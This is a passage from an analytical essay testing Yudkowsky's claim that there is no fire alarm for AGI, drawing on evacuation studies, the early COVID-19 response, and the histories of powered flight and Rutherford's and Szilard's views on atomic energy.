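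The test can't show that the hesitation was embarrassment, because it changes other things besides q. If everyone carries out P, P is more likely to work, and no rival gains from one person's restraint. The test also assumes that everyone thinks P is the right policy, which removes much of the doubt about whether it is.

Suppose a company is considering whether to delay its most advanced system, and nobody would mock it for delaying, so S is zero. If it delays alone, it makes the world only slightly safer, so B is 2, and it loses business, so C is 5. With p at 0.5, the total is 1 − 5 = −4. If all its competitors delay as well, B might rise to 20 and the total to 10 − 5 = +5. Its managers would feel quite differently about the two situations, for reasons unrelated to embarrassment.

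A better test would change one thing at a time. The managers could first imagine that everyone would admire them for delaying but no competitor would follow. If they would delay in that case, they were probably worried about their reputation. They could then imagine that every competitor had agreed to delay, but the public and their own colleagues still found the idea absurd. If they would delay only in this second case, competition was the obstacle. Even this test relies on people predicting their own reactions, and the students in the seizure experiment were wrong about how much other listeners had influenced them.

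### Reasons for inaction that no alarm would remove

Some people hold back because they think the danger is small. A signal that only made precautions respectable would not change their minds, and one that convinced everyone that AGI was near would not settle whether it was dangerous. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 AI experts, more than three-quarters agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but the rest did not. Experts' public estimates of the risk also differ too widely for them all to be hiding the same fear. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, one of the best-known researchers in the field, thinks it is effectively zero.

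The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports on a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, most of whom did not name existential risk when asked what worried them most about AI. That is weaker evidence of doubt than it looks, because someone can take a danger seriously and still worry more about something else. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* argues instead that the field's inaction comes more from habits of mind than from confident beliefs about how AGI will turn out. If so, many researchers may have estimates of p that would justify some precautions, and the doubt they express can't fully explain the inaction.

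Competition is a different obstacle, and how much an alarm would help depends on what the competitors want. If two companies would each prefer to slow down provided the other did too, they are like the colleagues on the bus, and what they lack is common knowledge. But if each would rather press on whatever the other does, because the leader expects to win the market, they could have common knowledge of the danger and still race. They would need an enforceable agreement to stop. States that fear each other's weapons may be in the same position. An alarm could even make matters worse, since competitors who learn that AGI is close also learn that the reward for winning is close. Still, rivals seem unlikely to negotiate limits on something that half of them think is decades away, so an alarm might be necessary for an agreement but not sufficient.

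People may also be unsure what to do. In a fire, the obvious response is to go outside. Yudkowsky leaves his policy P unspecified, and people who share an estimate of 50% could favor more alignment research, slower development, new laws, or doing nothing. Grace argues that an alarm may make mild caution respectable, such as going to take a look, but someone who thinks it is time to jump out of the window will feel nearly as foolish as before. For many problems, she finds it hard to imagine a piece of evidence that would get everyone to agree on a reasonable response.

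### Gradual escalation

Grace thinks that people normally respond to danger by talking. For example, someone casually asks whether anyone else can smell something, another person wonders if it is smoke, and a third gets up to look. At each step people express slightly more or less worry than before and watch how the others react, until the group settles on concern or calm. Embarrassment distorts this process, because people make their early reports as jokes and a joke in reply can end the discussion, but it does not usually stop the process altogether.

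Grace expects concern about AI to spread in the same way. A researcher who doesn't want to sound like a fervent believer in AGI can still wonder aloud whether image recognition might be misused. If people respond well, she can be a little more alarmist next time. She may try the idea on a partner or close friend first. Grace compares this with a society in which most people think the world is flat and are reluctant to seem odd by disagreeing. An event that made it undeniable to everyone that the world is round would be welcome, but such events don't really happen. Evidence, discussion and a few people willing to look odd could correct the mistake without one.

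This is close to a threshold cascade, with two additions. People can take small and partly private steps, so the first move is easier than breaking a window. And after a few people have moved, they have one another for company. Grace suggests that such groups come to enjoy their own members' approval and to look down slightly on everyone else, which makes it easier to join and stay. The group that remains unconcerned can do the same. By then, a person deciding whether to express alarm about AI may worry less about looking frightened than about which camp she will seem to belong to. It would then be hard for an alarm to produce common knowledge, because each camp would interpret it in its own way.

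Grace is right that people have often become worried about things without a single decisive signal, but they might have done better with one. Ways of creating common knowledge take effort to set up, so they may be missing just because nobody made the effort.

Another objection to Grace's account is that small steps take time. In Granovetter's square, one more person joins at each step, so it takes 99 steps after the first window breaks for everyone to join. That is under two hours if each step takes a minute, but more than eight years if each takes a month because people have to publish, meet and read each other's work. The process would be much faster if many people had similar thresholds, since dozens could join at once, but nothing ties its speed to the speed of AI development. Grace admits that the process doesn't look obviously up to the challenge. In a footnote, she adds that she is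 more worried about AI than most people and suspects that by the time everyone is ready to act together, it will be too late.

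## How do people respond to real fire alarms?

Yudkowsky claimed from his own experience that people readily leave a building when a fire alarm rings. Researchers who time evacuations have found that people usually hesitate first, and may not leave at all if nobody in charge backs up the alarm. Fire-safety researchers use the term "pre-evacuation delay" for the time between the alarm and a person's first move to leave.

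### The delay before people move

Sime (1992), in *Human Behaviour in Fires*, summarised a three-year research project for the British Home Office. His team watched students evacuate two lecture theatres at Portsmouth Polytechnic when an alarm interrupted their lectures, and repeated the exercise a year later with new students and video cameras. In the second exercise, the average student in one theatre took 31.7 seconds to start moving and another 13.9 seconds to get out. In the other theatre, the averages were 33.2 and 15.8 seconds. About two-thirds of the evacuation time in each theatre therefore passed before students started moving.

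They did this in unusually favourable conditions, since they were awake, knew the room, and had a lecturer asking them to leave. Sime expected much longer delays in places such as hotels, where people may be asleep. British guidance at the time calculated evacuation times from the width of the exits, at 40 people a minute for each unit of width, as if everyone set off when the bell rang. Sime suggested allowing at least two and a half minutes for people to start, and as long again for them to leave.

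After a fire alarm, people spend much of the delay before they leave trying to find out what is going on. Sime's team reconstructed 862 actions by 60 people in a night-time fire at a seaside boarding house. Typically, a resident noticed a noise or an alarm, went to the door of the room to investigate, and only then tried to escape. In the Protective Action Decision Model, which disaster researchers use to explain such behaviour, people who receive a warning ask whether something is really happening, whether it threatens them, what they could do about it, and whether they need to do it now. Someone who can't answer one of these questions looks for more information, often from the people nearby, before doing anything else.

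The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied the same delay on a far larger scale in its 2005 report on the evacuation of the World Trade Center, using more than 1,000 interviews with survivors. In the first tower to be hit, the median survivor on floor 76 or below took 3 minutes to start leaving. Survivors on floors 77 to 91, just below the impact, took longer, with a median of 5 minutes, though some of them may have had to deal with debris or injured colleagues. The best predictors of delay were which floor people were on, whether they had come across signs such as smoke or damage, and whether they had looked for more information.

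The fire command station in the lobby repeatedly tried to order an evacuation, but the crash had damaged the equipment and nobody upstairs heard the announcements. So these people were not responding to an alarm in the usual sense. Their delay shows how long people can take to act on strong evidence when nobody tells them what to do.

People in the second tower had 16 minutes before another aircraft hit their own building. At about 9:00 an announcement told them to return to their offices, which many survivors described as an obstacle to their evacuation. Less than a minute before the impact, another announcement told them to leave if conditions on their floor warranted it. By then, about three-quarters of the people who had been above the 78th floor had already gone down past the floors that the aircraft would hit. Most of them had therefore started to leave an undamaged building without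 being told to. This supports Grace's view that people can respond to danger without an alarm, although a burning skyscraper next door is much less ambiguous than smoke from a vent.

### The diners at Woolworths

Ten people died in a fire at the Woolworths store in Manchester in May 1979, and writers often cite it as an example of people ignoring an alarm. Grace repeats a version in which diners in the store's restaurant would not leave before they had paid or finished eating, though she has some doubt about how well supported it is. She quotes the evacuation expert Ed Galea, who said that people who had bought a meal thought they had time to finish it, although they could see the smoke and hear the alarms. The Woolworths Museum, a website on the company's history, has a similar story about a fire at the Colchester store in 1973, when one elderly customer insisted on finishing the pot of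 tea she had paid for.

The Manchester fire gave people very little time to hesitate. Foster, who investigated it for the company's insurers, found in *Fire at Woolworths Manchester, 8 May 1979* that flames spread through a stack of furniture padded with polyurethane foam. Within about two minutes, a layer of smoke reached about two metres down from the ceiling across the whole floor, including the restaurant, which people were already evacuating. The smoke overcame nine customers very close to a fire-escape staircase, and an employee died nearby. According to the FBU, the British firefighters' union, he was trying to rescue shoppers, so at least one of the ten people who died had not stayed behind to eat.

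The Manchester fire is poor evidence that people will ignore an alarm to finish a meal. Sime's team analysed the movements of 132 people, about a quarter of those in the store. Staff received the warning late and communicated badly with one another and with customers, and one of the exits was locked. The government also concentrated on the speed of the fire. Hansard (1980), the record of the British Parliament, shows that the Home Secretary accepted the official report on the disaster and singled out the need to control displays of foam-filled furniture. Some diners probably did linger, and they may have died as a result. But Sime's first group of students took about three minutes to empty their lecture theatres, so even a fairly prompt response to a late warning might have been too slow in Manchester.

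### How an alarm gets people out

If people don't leave simply because they hear a bell, something else must explain why alarms work as often as they do. Grace considered several possible mechanisms and guessed that real alarms use a mixture of them.

She thinks that alarms mostly help by alerting people who have had little or no sign of a fire, for instance because they are asleep. Sime's case studies support her. In two night fires, the one at the boarding house and another at a nurses' home, many residents first learned of the danger from an alarm. Waking people up is a benefit unrelated to embarrassment. Yudkowsky compared an alarm with smoke that people could already see, so he left out the case where an alarm is most clearly useful as evidence.

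There is better evidence that authority affects people who are awake and in company. In Sime's first exercise, one lecturer walked to the fire exit and told everyone to leave that way, and all 77 students did. A year later, the lecturer in the same theatre asked students to leave without saying which exit to use, and only 70% used that one. The first exercise also took about twice as long as the second, for which Sime had briefed both lecturers to ask their students to leave. This is also consistent with an effect of authority, but Sime couldn't explain the difference with any certainty, and the two exercises involved different students.

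In *To Prevent ‘Panic’ in an Underground Emergency: Why Not Tell People the Truth?* (1991), Proulx and Sime compared a bell alone with spoken instructions and staff in an underground station in Newcastle, and found that the bell alone was the least effective. An announcement gives people both information and an order, so the comparison can't show which of the two people responded to.

Grace describes a film of an audience hearing a fire alarm. People stayed in their seats, many of them increasingly nervous, and waited for someone to tell them what to do. Several assumed that somebody would lead them out if it mattered. When a person in a vest told them to go, they left quickly. In the filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the people who stayed put among calm actors could also hear an alarm. Neither film shows how common this is, but a ringing alarm clearly doesn't always stop people from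 being influenced by calm companions.

Other people leave because of a rule set beforehand. Sime's team interviewed 42 of the students from the second exercise, and most had assumed that the alarm was a drill. They said they would have thought the same in a real fire unless they had learned something more, yet everyone left. Yudkowsky is right that people will leave for an alarm that they don't take as a sign of fire, but permission to leave can't fully explain why they went.

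The toy formula from the previous section shows the difficulty. A student who is sure that the alarm is a drill has a p of about zero, so even if everyone approves of leaving, she has nothing to set against the cost, C, and should stay in her seat. To explain why she goes, the formula needs another term, A, for the trouble she would get into by staying:

pB − C − S(1 − q) + A > 0

When p is zero and everyone approves, she leaves if A is greater than C. A could be an argument with a fire warden, the lecturer's displeasure, or the discomfort of being the only person still sitting down. C may also have been small, since few students mind an interruption to a lecture. Grace similarly argues that if staying means a conflict with the university police or the fire brigade, even a student who isn't frightened has a good reason to go, so leaving doesn't make anyone look frightened.

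She also explains how the people who impose such rules avoid the same embarrassment. A dean who writes an evacuation policy does so long before any fire, so nobody thinks he is panicking. The staff who enforce it are following a procedure, and would have to answer to their superiors if they didn't. An individual can do something similar by announcing in advance that she isn't worried about the smoke but will leave if the alarm goes off. Grace doubts that this explains much about real alarms, though she thinks some people approach AI this way.

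None of these studies isolates Grace's other mechanisms. One is that an alarm gives people evidence they can cite. Someone who gets up to check for a fire can point to the ringing alarm instead of asking others to trust her sense of smell. This is plausible, and it doesn't require everyone to respond together. Another mechanism is that the noise is painful. Grace lived in an Oxford dormitory whose alarm was so loud that leaving was a relief. Noise must help in some buildings, but the audience in the film sat through it.

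The remaining explanation is Yudkowsky's own, that an alarm creates common knowledge of a fire. The audience in the film all heard the same alarm and still stayed in their seats. Most of Sime's students didn't believe there was a fire, so the bell didn't make one common knowledge among them. They may well have had common knowledge that everyone is supposed to leave when the bell rings, in which case Yudkowsky is partly right. But they would have learned this from schools and employers over many years, and the same bell would mean nothing to people never taught to respond to it.

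### Drills and false alarms

Most alarms that people hear are false, and each false alarm gives them a reason to take the next one less seriously. Grace says that she fled the Oxford dormitory so many times in quick succession that she was fairly unconcerned about fire by the last. She also collected posts from people who were ignoring alarms in an airport, a hospital, a subway station and their own homes. In one, a woman had to persuade a group of men, including representatives of the town fire marshal, to leave a meeting. The posts show that people ignore alarms in many settings, but they don't show how often this happens.

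The formula may explain why false alarms matter more in some buildings than in others. In the earlier example, a person thought the alarm had a 10% chance of being real, which gave a total of +0.6, so she left. If false alarms reduce that chance to 5%, the total falls to −0.4 and she stays. But if a warden would make it awkward to stay, so that A is 1, the total returns to +0.6 and she leaves. An organisation that enforces its rule can therefore tolerate many false alarms, and even add to them by holding drills. A drill makes the bell somewhat less credible, but it teaches people what to do when the bell rings.

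How much drills help in a disaster is less clear. About two-thirds of the people in the World Trade Center had taken part in at least one drill in the previous 12 months, but NIST did not find drills among the best predictors of how quickly people started to leave. Sime found stronger evidence that everyday habit affects how people leave. They preferred exits they used regularly, and when the polytechnic labelled one door as a fire exit only and made it harder to open from outside, fewer people left through it in the next evacuation. He concluded that people are less likely to use an escape route in an emergency if they are allowed to use it only in emergencies.

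### An institution rather than an event

The evacuation research partly supports what Yudkowsky said about alarms. People do leave in response to a signal that they consider weak evidence of fire, or no evidence at all. But they do so most reliably in buildings where someone has authority over them and where they know the rule to leave when the alarm sounds and have practised following it. Yudkowsky seems to have generalised from such buildings.

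Most of Sime's students privately doubted the alarm, but they left because someone had decided in advance what they should do when the bell rang. A disputed signal, which is all that Yudkowsky expected for AGI, can therefore be enough if people have agreed beforehand how to respond to it. On this reading, AGI lacks an institution that has chosen a signal, decided what people should do when it appears, and taught them to do it. Without one, even a dramatic breakthrough in AI would leave people waiting for someone in authority to tell them what to do, like the audience in the film.

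Grace similarly observes that people build fire alarms rather than finding them in nature. She imagines a university that occasionally panicked about AI and required all its researchers to go outside and work on the problem for a while. She says a powerful institution could do this, although its timing would probably be no better than anyone else's, just as a dormitory alarm is no better than the residents at judging the danger of burnt toast.

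A defender of Yudkowsky can accept all this and still say that nobody should wait for an alarm. No such institution existed for AGI when he wrote, and building one would require people to agree on a trigger and a response while they still disagreed about the danger. Fire safety didn't face that problem to the same degree, because fires kept happening and nobody could deny them afterwards. According to NIST, the Triangle Shirtwaist fire killed 145 people in New York in 1911 and led to recommendations for fireproof stairways and automatic sprinklers in tall buildings. The city's high-rise fire law of 1973 was largely a reaction to a fire at One New York Plaza in 1970 and several others around that time. Britain brought in its rules on flammable furniture in 1988, nine years after the Manchester fire that, by Foster's account, started the push for them.

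In each case people learned from a disaster and had years to act on the lesson before the next one. If Yudkowsky is right about the danger, a disaster with AGI might leave no one able to write the rules. His advice not to wait still holds, but his prediction becomes that people will not build an alarm in time, and they could prove him wrong by building one.

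## Did people wait for permission to act in early 2020?

Governments and the public had about ten weeks of warning about COVID-19 before most Western countries locked down. The World Health Organization issued its official alarm a month into that period. If people facing an ambiguous danger mainly need permission to act, that alarm should have made a large difference, but in most countries it didn't.

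### From the first reports to the closures

*COVID-19* (2021), by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness & Response, reconstructs the early events from published studies, interviews and internal WHO documents. On 30 December 2019, the health authority in Wuhan sent hospitals two urgent notices about an unexplained pneumonia. WHO learned of the outbreak the next day and formally alerted every government on 5 January. It advised that the disease might spread between people, though nobody had confirmed this. The Panel thinks WHO could also have told governments to assume the disease was spreading this way, given what doctors know about respiratory infections. A government that imposed drastic measures then would have been acting on a few dozen cases in one city.

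On 20 January Chinese experts announced on television that the disease was spreading from person to person. Three days later China locked down Wuhan, after reporting 830 cases and 25 deaths. Anyone who followed the news now knew that a government thought the disease serious enough to confine a whole city. Even so, WHO's emergency committee, which met on 22 and 23 January, was split on whether to recommend declaring an international emergency.

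WHO declared COVID-19 an international public health emergency on 30 January 2020, when there were 98 known cases in 18 countries outside China. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response calls such a declaration "the loudest alarm" available to WHO's Director-General. WHO's Emergency Committee said that countries could still interrupt the spread if they found and isolated cases early, traced contacts and promoted social distancing. It did not recommend travel restrictions, so a government that closed its borders would have gone beyond official advice.

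Over the next few weeks, people who worried in public risked ridicule. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander collected examples in *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. Vox tweeted that the virus would not become a deadly pandemic, and the Daily Beast called flu the real threat. On 13 February Vox also published an article mocking people in Silicon Valley for their precautions. By 21 February there were outbreaks in Iran and Italy.

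On 11 March, with 118,000 reported cases in 114 countries, the Director-General complained of "alarming levels of inaction" and called the outbreak a pandemic. "We have rung the alarm bell loud and clear", he said (Common Dreams, 2020). Italy had locked down two days earlier, and the United States declared a national emergency two days later. *A year of living distantly*, a review of government restrictions during the first year of the pandemic, describes their initial adoption as "sudden and widespread".

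### Embarrassment or bad reasoning

In *Seeing the Smoke*, a post on his blog Putanumonit dated 27 February 2020, Jacob Falkovich compared the public's response to the coronavirus with the smoke-filled room experiment. He wrote that the worst thing that could happen to his readers was to be seen doing something about the virus "before you're given permission to". He then gave them permission, and told them to read about the symptoms and stock up on food, water and medicine. A month's supply of dry food and disinfectant wipes cost about $100, yet most people he had spoken to refused to prepare even that much. He thought journalists would rather miss the story of the decade, and traders would rather miss billions in profits, than look strange.

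Falkovich himself had hesitated. On 17 February Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how markets should react to an obvious looming pandemic. Most people who replied thought the markets should be panicking, noticed that they weren't, and decided to trust the markets. Falkovich thought about it for a long time and then sold 10% of his shares. When he published his post ten days later, the stock market had fallen 7% that week and the press was becoming more worried, so he gave permission only after opinion had begun to turn.

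A reader in Australia later thanked him for the post, which had led the reader to stock up on food and take a child out of school before the schools closed, as is supposed to happen in a cascade. But the reader had previously ignored the virus because investors appeared unworried, so the earlier inaction seems to have come more from being misled by other people's calm than from fear of embarrassment.

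In *On “armchair epidemiology”* (2020), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson apologised to a friend who had emailed him on 4 February. He had failed to warn her adequately, he wrote, because he was afraid of being jeered at. Both her parents had since caught the disease. Aaronson was writing in March, when he knew how things had turned out, and he may have remembered his February fears as clearer than they were. Still, he directly admitted the motive that Yudkowsky could only infer from the smoke experiment.

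Embarrassment is a less convincing explanation for inaction when nobody is watching. People can buy tinned food without telling their friends, and traders can sell shares without explaining why. Falkovich mentioned that respirators had sold out or were selling for four times the usual price, so many people had apparently been buying them, whatever they said in conversation.

Forecasts made at the time also suggest that much of the doubt was sincere. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had spent decades identifying "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction. On 20 February, superforecasters gave only a 3% chance that there would be more than 200,000 cases a month later, and there were. The stock market had reached a record high on 12 February. Superforecasters and investors gain by being right, so their estimates are something like the silent button that would have improved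 the smoke experiment. They are an imperfect substitute, because someone could have expected a terrible pandemic and still thought that it would take more than a month to reach 200,000 cases.

Alexander concluded that the pandemic had been very hard to predict in mid-February, and that the real failure was in how people handled uncertainty, because they treated an unproven danger as though it didn't exist. He had once surveyed a forum on probabilistic reasoning, where many regular users had paid to have their brains frozen after death in case future technology could revive them. On average, these regulars gave the procedure a 12% chance of working, while a control group with no interest in it gave 15%. But the regulars thought a 12% chance was worth paying for. By the same reasoning, if experts had put the chance of a devastating pandemic at 10%, newspapers should have made that the headline.

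In the toy formula from earlier, Falkovich thought that the penalty for looking foolish, S, was too large, while Alexander thought that people were rounding a small p down to zero. Alexander's explanation fits the official advice on face masks better, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had also advised the public against masks in earlier epidemics, before anyone had to worry about looking foolish over COVID-19. He traced this advice to a habit in medicine of treating anything not proved in randomised trials as ineffective. Still, the two explanations overlap, since a doctor who recommends an unproven measure may lose the respect of colleagues who expect proof.

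Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, made a wrong prediction about the virus but still gave good advice. On 6 February she wrote that it probably wouldn't be a nightmare pandemic, but that it was too soon to tell people not to worry. She then wrote an article urging readers to buy essential supplies. She did this without being sure of the danger, and the only alarm she could rely on was WHO's declaration.

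### What Americans did before they had to

*Fear, lockdown, and diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2020) used mobile-phone records to count customer visits to more than 2.25 million American businesses. Visits fell by about 60% between the start of March and the week of 12 April. They had already fallen a long way by the time most states and counties ordered people to stay at home, in late March or early April.

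Goolsbee and Syverson measured the effect of the orders by comparing businesses in the same commuting area during the same week. For example, Moline and Rock Island, in Illinois, were under a stay-at-home order, while neighbouring Davenport and Bettendorf, in Iowa, were not. Visits collapsed on both sides of these boundaries, and the orders accounted for only about 7 percentage points of the overall 60-point fall. A simpler analysis that ignored the fear common to both sides would have suggested that the orders cut visits by about half.

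Most of the remaining fall in visits seems to have come from fear of infection. Visits fell further in counties that had reported more deaths, and customers switched from busy shops to quieter ones in the same trade. When governments lifted their orders, visits rose by only 6.8%, about as much as they had fallen when the orders came in.

These results are strong evidence that Americans didn't wait for legal orders, but much weaker evidence that they didn't wait for permission, which can also come from an employer, the news or the sight of neighbours staying at home. People on both sides of a county line shared most of those influences, so comparing them can't measure their effect. By the end of March, someone in Davenport would hardly have looked foolish for staying at home, whatever the law in Iowa.

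The weekly figures also begin on 1 March, so they miss the weeks in which caution still seemed odd. A February poll of how worried people were, and how worried they thought others were, would be a better test. It could reveal pluralistic ignorance, with many people worried but believing that others were not. It could also show that most people were calm and knew that others were too, in which case they were not waiting for permission.

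### Why the January alarm failed

The Panel calls February 2020 "a lost month". Most countries took no forceful action until March, when they had widespread cases at home, saw the disease spreading elsewhere, or had hospitals filling with patients. It is easy to compare these governments to the people in the smoke-filled room, each watching the others do nothing.

The Panel gave two reasons for the delay. Governments didn't fully appreciate the threat or know how to respond, and while they were unsure how bad it would be, waiting seemed less damaging than acting. Fear of embarrassment may be part of the second reason, because a minister who closes schools for an outbreak that fades away will look foolish. But closing schools is also expensive, which is a reason to wait even without that fear.

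Many governments also seem not to have understood what the January declaration meant. As COVID-19 spread, people increasingly called on WHO to describe it as a pandemic, a word that the international health regulations neither use nor define. The Panel says the people making these calls did not realise that WHO had already sounded its loudest alarm. Unlike Sime's students when the bell rang, most governments had no habit of responding to such a declaration. The regulations also emphasised what countries should avoid doing more than what they should do.

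The WHO Director-General's statement of 11 March looks more like Yudkowsky's idea of an alarm. He said that calling the outbreak a pandemic "doesn't change what countries should do", according to WHO's transcript (2020). If governments still acted because he had used the word, he had changed what was acceptable without giving them new evidence about the virus.

It is hard to tell whether countries were waiting for permission, because the epidemic was growing so quickly. Falkovich wrote in late February that cases outside China were doubling every five days. At that rate, the 98 cases of 30 January would become about 29,000 by 11 March. Many countries would have reached a frightening number of cases at about the same time, and might have closed down together even if none had been waiting. According to *Effect of COVID-19 Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions and the Implications for Human Rights*,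 even democratic governments ordered national lockdowns on limited evidence that they would contain the disease. Governments may therefore have been copying one another, or they may just have been desperate.

Some governments had acted much earlier, a handful of them before confirming a single case. The Panel links early action to experience of previous epidemics, especially the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a related disease. SARS had led governments in east and south-east Asia to set up clear chains of command and central health agencies. They received the same warning as Europe and North America, but already had a plan for responding to it. Formal preparedness scores were a poor guide to what countries would do and how well they would cope. The United States ranked highest on one of these measures, the Global Health Security Index.

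Vaccine developers did not wait for the alarm either. By 20 January, when there were fewer than 600 known cases worldwide, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, a non-profit launched in 2017, was sponsoring some of the first vaccine candidates. WHO declared an emergency ten days later. The coalition's staff were unlikely to look foolish for preparing for an epidemic, since that was their job.

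Even the closures of March did not produce common knowledge of how much caution was right. Grace describes waves of rising and falling concern, in which people criticised one another for doing too much or too little, and doubts that there was ever near-universal agreement on anything. This counts against the strict version of Yudkowsky's theory, because governments and individuals made enormous sacrifices without common knowledge, though it doesn't show that they acted soon enough.

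### The warnings that people forget

Alexander quotes Aaronson's list of people who were right about the virus early. It includes both Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, so being early about COVID-19 did not depend on sharing Yudkowsky's views about AI. Aaronson compiled the list after the fact, and there is no matching list of people who were just as worried about outbreaks that faded away. Without one, nobody can say how reliable the early warners were.

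In February 2020, Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist and journalist, wrote that people had a civic duty to prepare for the coronavirus. She had given a similar warning about Ebola in 2014, quoting a CDC projection of a million cases by the end of the year. There were about 30,000. Alexander doesn't count this as a mistake, because she was saying Ebola might become a disaster, and warnings like hers may have helped contain it. That is a fair defence of her reasoning, but it means her being right about COVID-19 is weak evidence that she could tell the two outbreaks apart.

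Some of Falkovich's readers raised the same problem before they knew the outcome. One pointed out that recent virus scares such as Ebola had grown exponentially for a while and then levelled off. Another thought basic preparations were obviously right, but that Falkovich would very probably look foolish for them in six months. Falkovich had put the death rate at about 20 times that of flu, while a reader using infections on the *Diamond Princess* cruise ship calculated less than half of that. Falkovich deserves some credit for publishing before he could know the answer, but people remember his post largely because he turned out to be right.

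The harm from a false alarm depends on how people respond to it. Suppose one frightening outbreak in ten becomes a pandemic. A household that spends $100 on supplies each time will spend $1,000 for every pandemic, and can eat most of the food anyway. A government that closes its schools each time will close them unnecessarily nine times for every pandemic. The case for acting despite the risk of embarrassment is therefore much stronger for small precautions, and the burdensome ones that AGI might require are more like closing schools.

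### How a pandemic differs from AGI

A commenter on the copy of Falkovich's *Seeing the Smoke* (2020) on the discussion site LessWrong called the epidemic "partly a test run" for a genuine existential risk. In most respects, governments had an easier problem than they would have with AGI. They had earlier epidemics to learn from, and agencies whose staff had trained for another one. They could also test for the virus, whereas there is no test for how close AGI is. Chinese scientists had developed a test by 10 January, and the virus's genetic sequence became public the next day. The early counts were too low, partly because countries at first tested mainly people with symptoms who had recently been in Wuhan, but everyone agreed on what they were trying to count.

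Governments could also see a response working. By late February, a joint WHO-China mission had judged that China's lockdown and other measures were quickly reducing transmission. No country has ever shown others how to bring a dangerous AGI under control. If most governments lost a month despite all these advantages, they could easily be slower about AI.

However, a virus that doubles every five days multiplies 64-fold in a month, which leaves little time for concern to spread gradually in the way Grace describes. By contrast, the argument about AGI has already gone on for years.

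But people may not get the kind of evidence about AGI that changed behaviour in March 2020. More Americans stayed at home when people in their own county were dying, and many governments acted when their hospitals began to fill. AGI might arrive without first causing comparable harm. The Panel also found that countries which responded late could still bring the virus under control, but a late response to AGI may not work.

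## Do major technologies arrive without recognised warning?

Nobody has seen AGI arrive before, so Yudkowsky turned to the history of other inventions. He wrote that important technologies very often still seem decades away five years before they appear, even to scientists close to the work. His main examples were powered flight and nuclear energy. His quotations are roughly accurate. But the nuclear physicists he quoted were answering narrower questions than he implied, a few people did see what was coming, and both technologies are famous partly because they came as a surprise.

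### Wilbur Wright's fifty years

Wilbur Wright later confessed that in 1901 he had told his brother Orville that nobody would fly for fifty years. He had "distrusted" himself and "avoided all predictions" ever since, according to Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright (7 quotes)*. He made the prediction in private, kept building anyway, and told the story after he knew he had been wrong. In 1900, in his first letter to the engineer Octave Chanute, he had written that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible to man" and expected it to cost him money, if not his life.

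The Wright brothers first flew on 17 December 1903, and their longest flight that day lasted 59 seconds. By October 1905 they had a practical aeroplane that could turn, circle and stay up for half an hour, according to American Heritage's *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe to Fly*, yet the press and the public still didn't know who they were. They then stopped flying until 1908, when Wilbur flew in public in France. So for several years most people missed both the arrival of powered flight and any warning of it. This supports Yudkowsky's argument better than the remark to Orville does.

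Some specialists were paying attention, however. Dayton History Books describes how Ferdinand Ferber, a French army captain who built gliders as a hobby, read a short article about the Wrights' 1900 experiments in a German ballooning magazine. He began writing to Chanute as early as 1901, and later to the Wrights. After Chanute gave a speech about their work, other French enthusiasts became interested too, although belief in flying machines had been at its lowest in France. The evidence was in print at least two years before the first flight, and a few readers thought it might matter, though they couldn't have predicted the date from it.

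### Rutherford's moonshine

Yudkowsky wrote that in 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, called net energy from atomic fission "moonshine". Rutherford was discussing experiments in which his colleagues John Cockcroft and E. T. S. Walton split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. He can't have been talking about fission, which nobody discovered until the end of 1938. In the Times report quoted in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), he accepted that splitting one nucleus with a proton might release much more energy than the proton had supplied, but said that on average nobody could expect to gain energy this way.

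Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) explain Rutherford's reasoning in *Nuclear Fission*. Only a tiny fraction of the protons hit a nucleus, so accelerating all of them took far more energy than the few hits released. Rutherford was comparing energy in with energy out, and he was right about that method. Yudkowsky misread his remark as a complaint about how laborious the work was. Europhysics News (2011) points out that Rutherford was right about any single reaction, and that his conclusion stopped holding only with a chain reaction.

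How far Rutherford meant to go is harder to settle, because the surviving versions of his remark differ. In the version Badash and colleagues quote, he dismissed anyone who thought atomic energy usable "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". That version contains no prediction. *Nature* left out the qualification and reported only that such hopes were "the merest moonshine". But a biography quotes him as saying that people were unlikely ever to control atomic energy well enough for it to have commercial value. That was a forecast, and it was wrong. Engineers generated electricity from a reactor in 1951, fourteen years after his death.

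The historian John Jenkin has suggested that Rutherford foresaw atomic weapons and deliberately played down the subject to postpone them. This fits a remark Rutherford made in 1916, that he hoped nobody would learn to release atomic energy until people had learned to live in peace. But it doesn't fit what he told an old friend in private, that he slept soundly because if atoms could be made to disintegrate in that way, it should have happened long ago on so old a planet. Badash and colleagues think he was probably just irritated by wild newspaper stories about limitless energy. If Jenkin is right, though, an expert's public dismissal may be a poor guide even to what that expert believes.

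Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany for London that year, read the newspaper reports. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) recalled thinking about the speech as he waited at a red light in Southampton Row. As he crossed, it occurred to him that if some element emitted two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough lump of it could sustain a chain reaction. James Chadwick had identified the neutron the year before, in Rutherford's laboratory. Because the neutron carries no electric charge, nuclei don't repel it as they repel protons, which removed one cause of the waste Rutherford had described.

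Szilard applied for a patent in the spring of 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He said he knew what a chain reaction would mean because he had read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities in 1956. Other physicists were unenthusiastic. Patrick Blackett told him he would have no luck with "such fantastic ideas" in England.

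Szilard had foreseen the mechanism but couldn't find the element. He first suspected beryllium, partly because the published mass of helium was wrong. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he had failed to make the process work. At almost exactly that time, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Germany were finding the reaction he needed. He heard about it in January and sent a telegram to reinstate the patent.

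### Fermi's ten per cent

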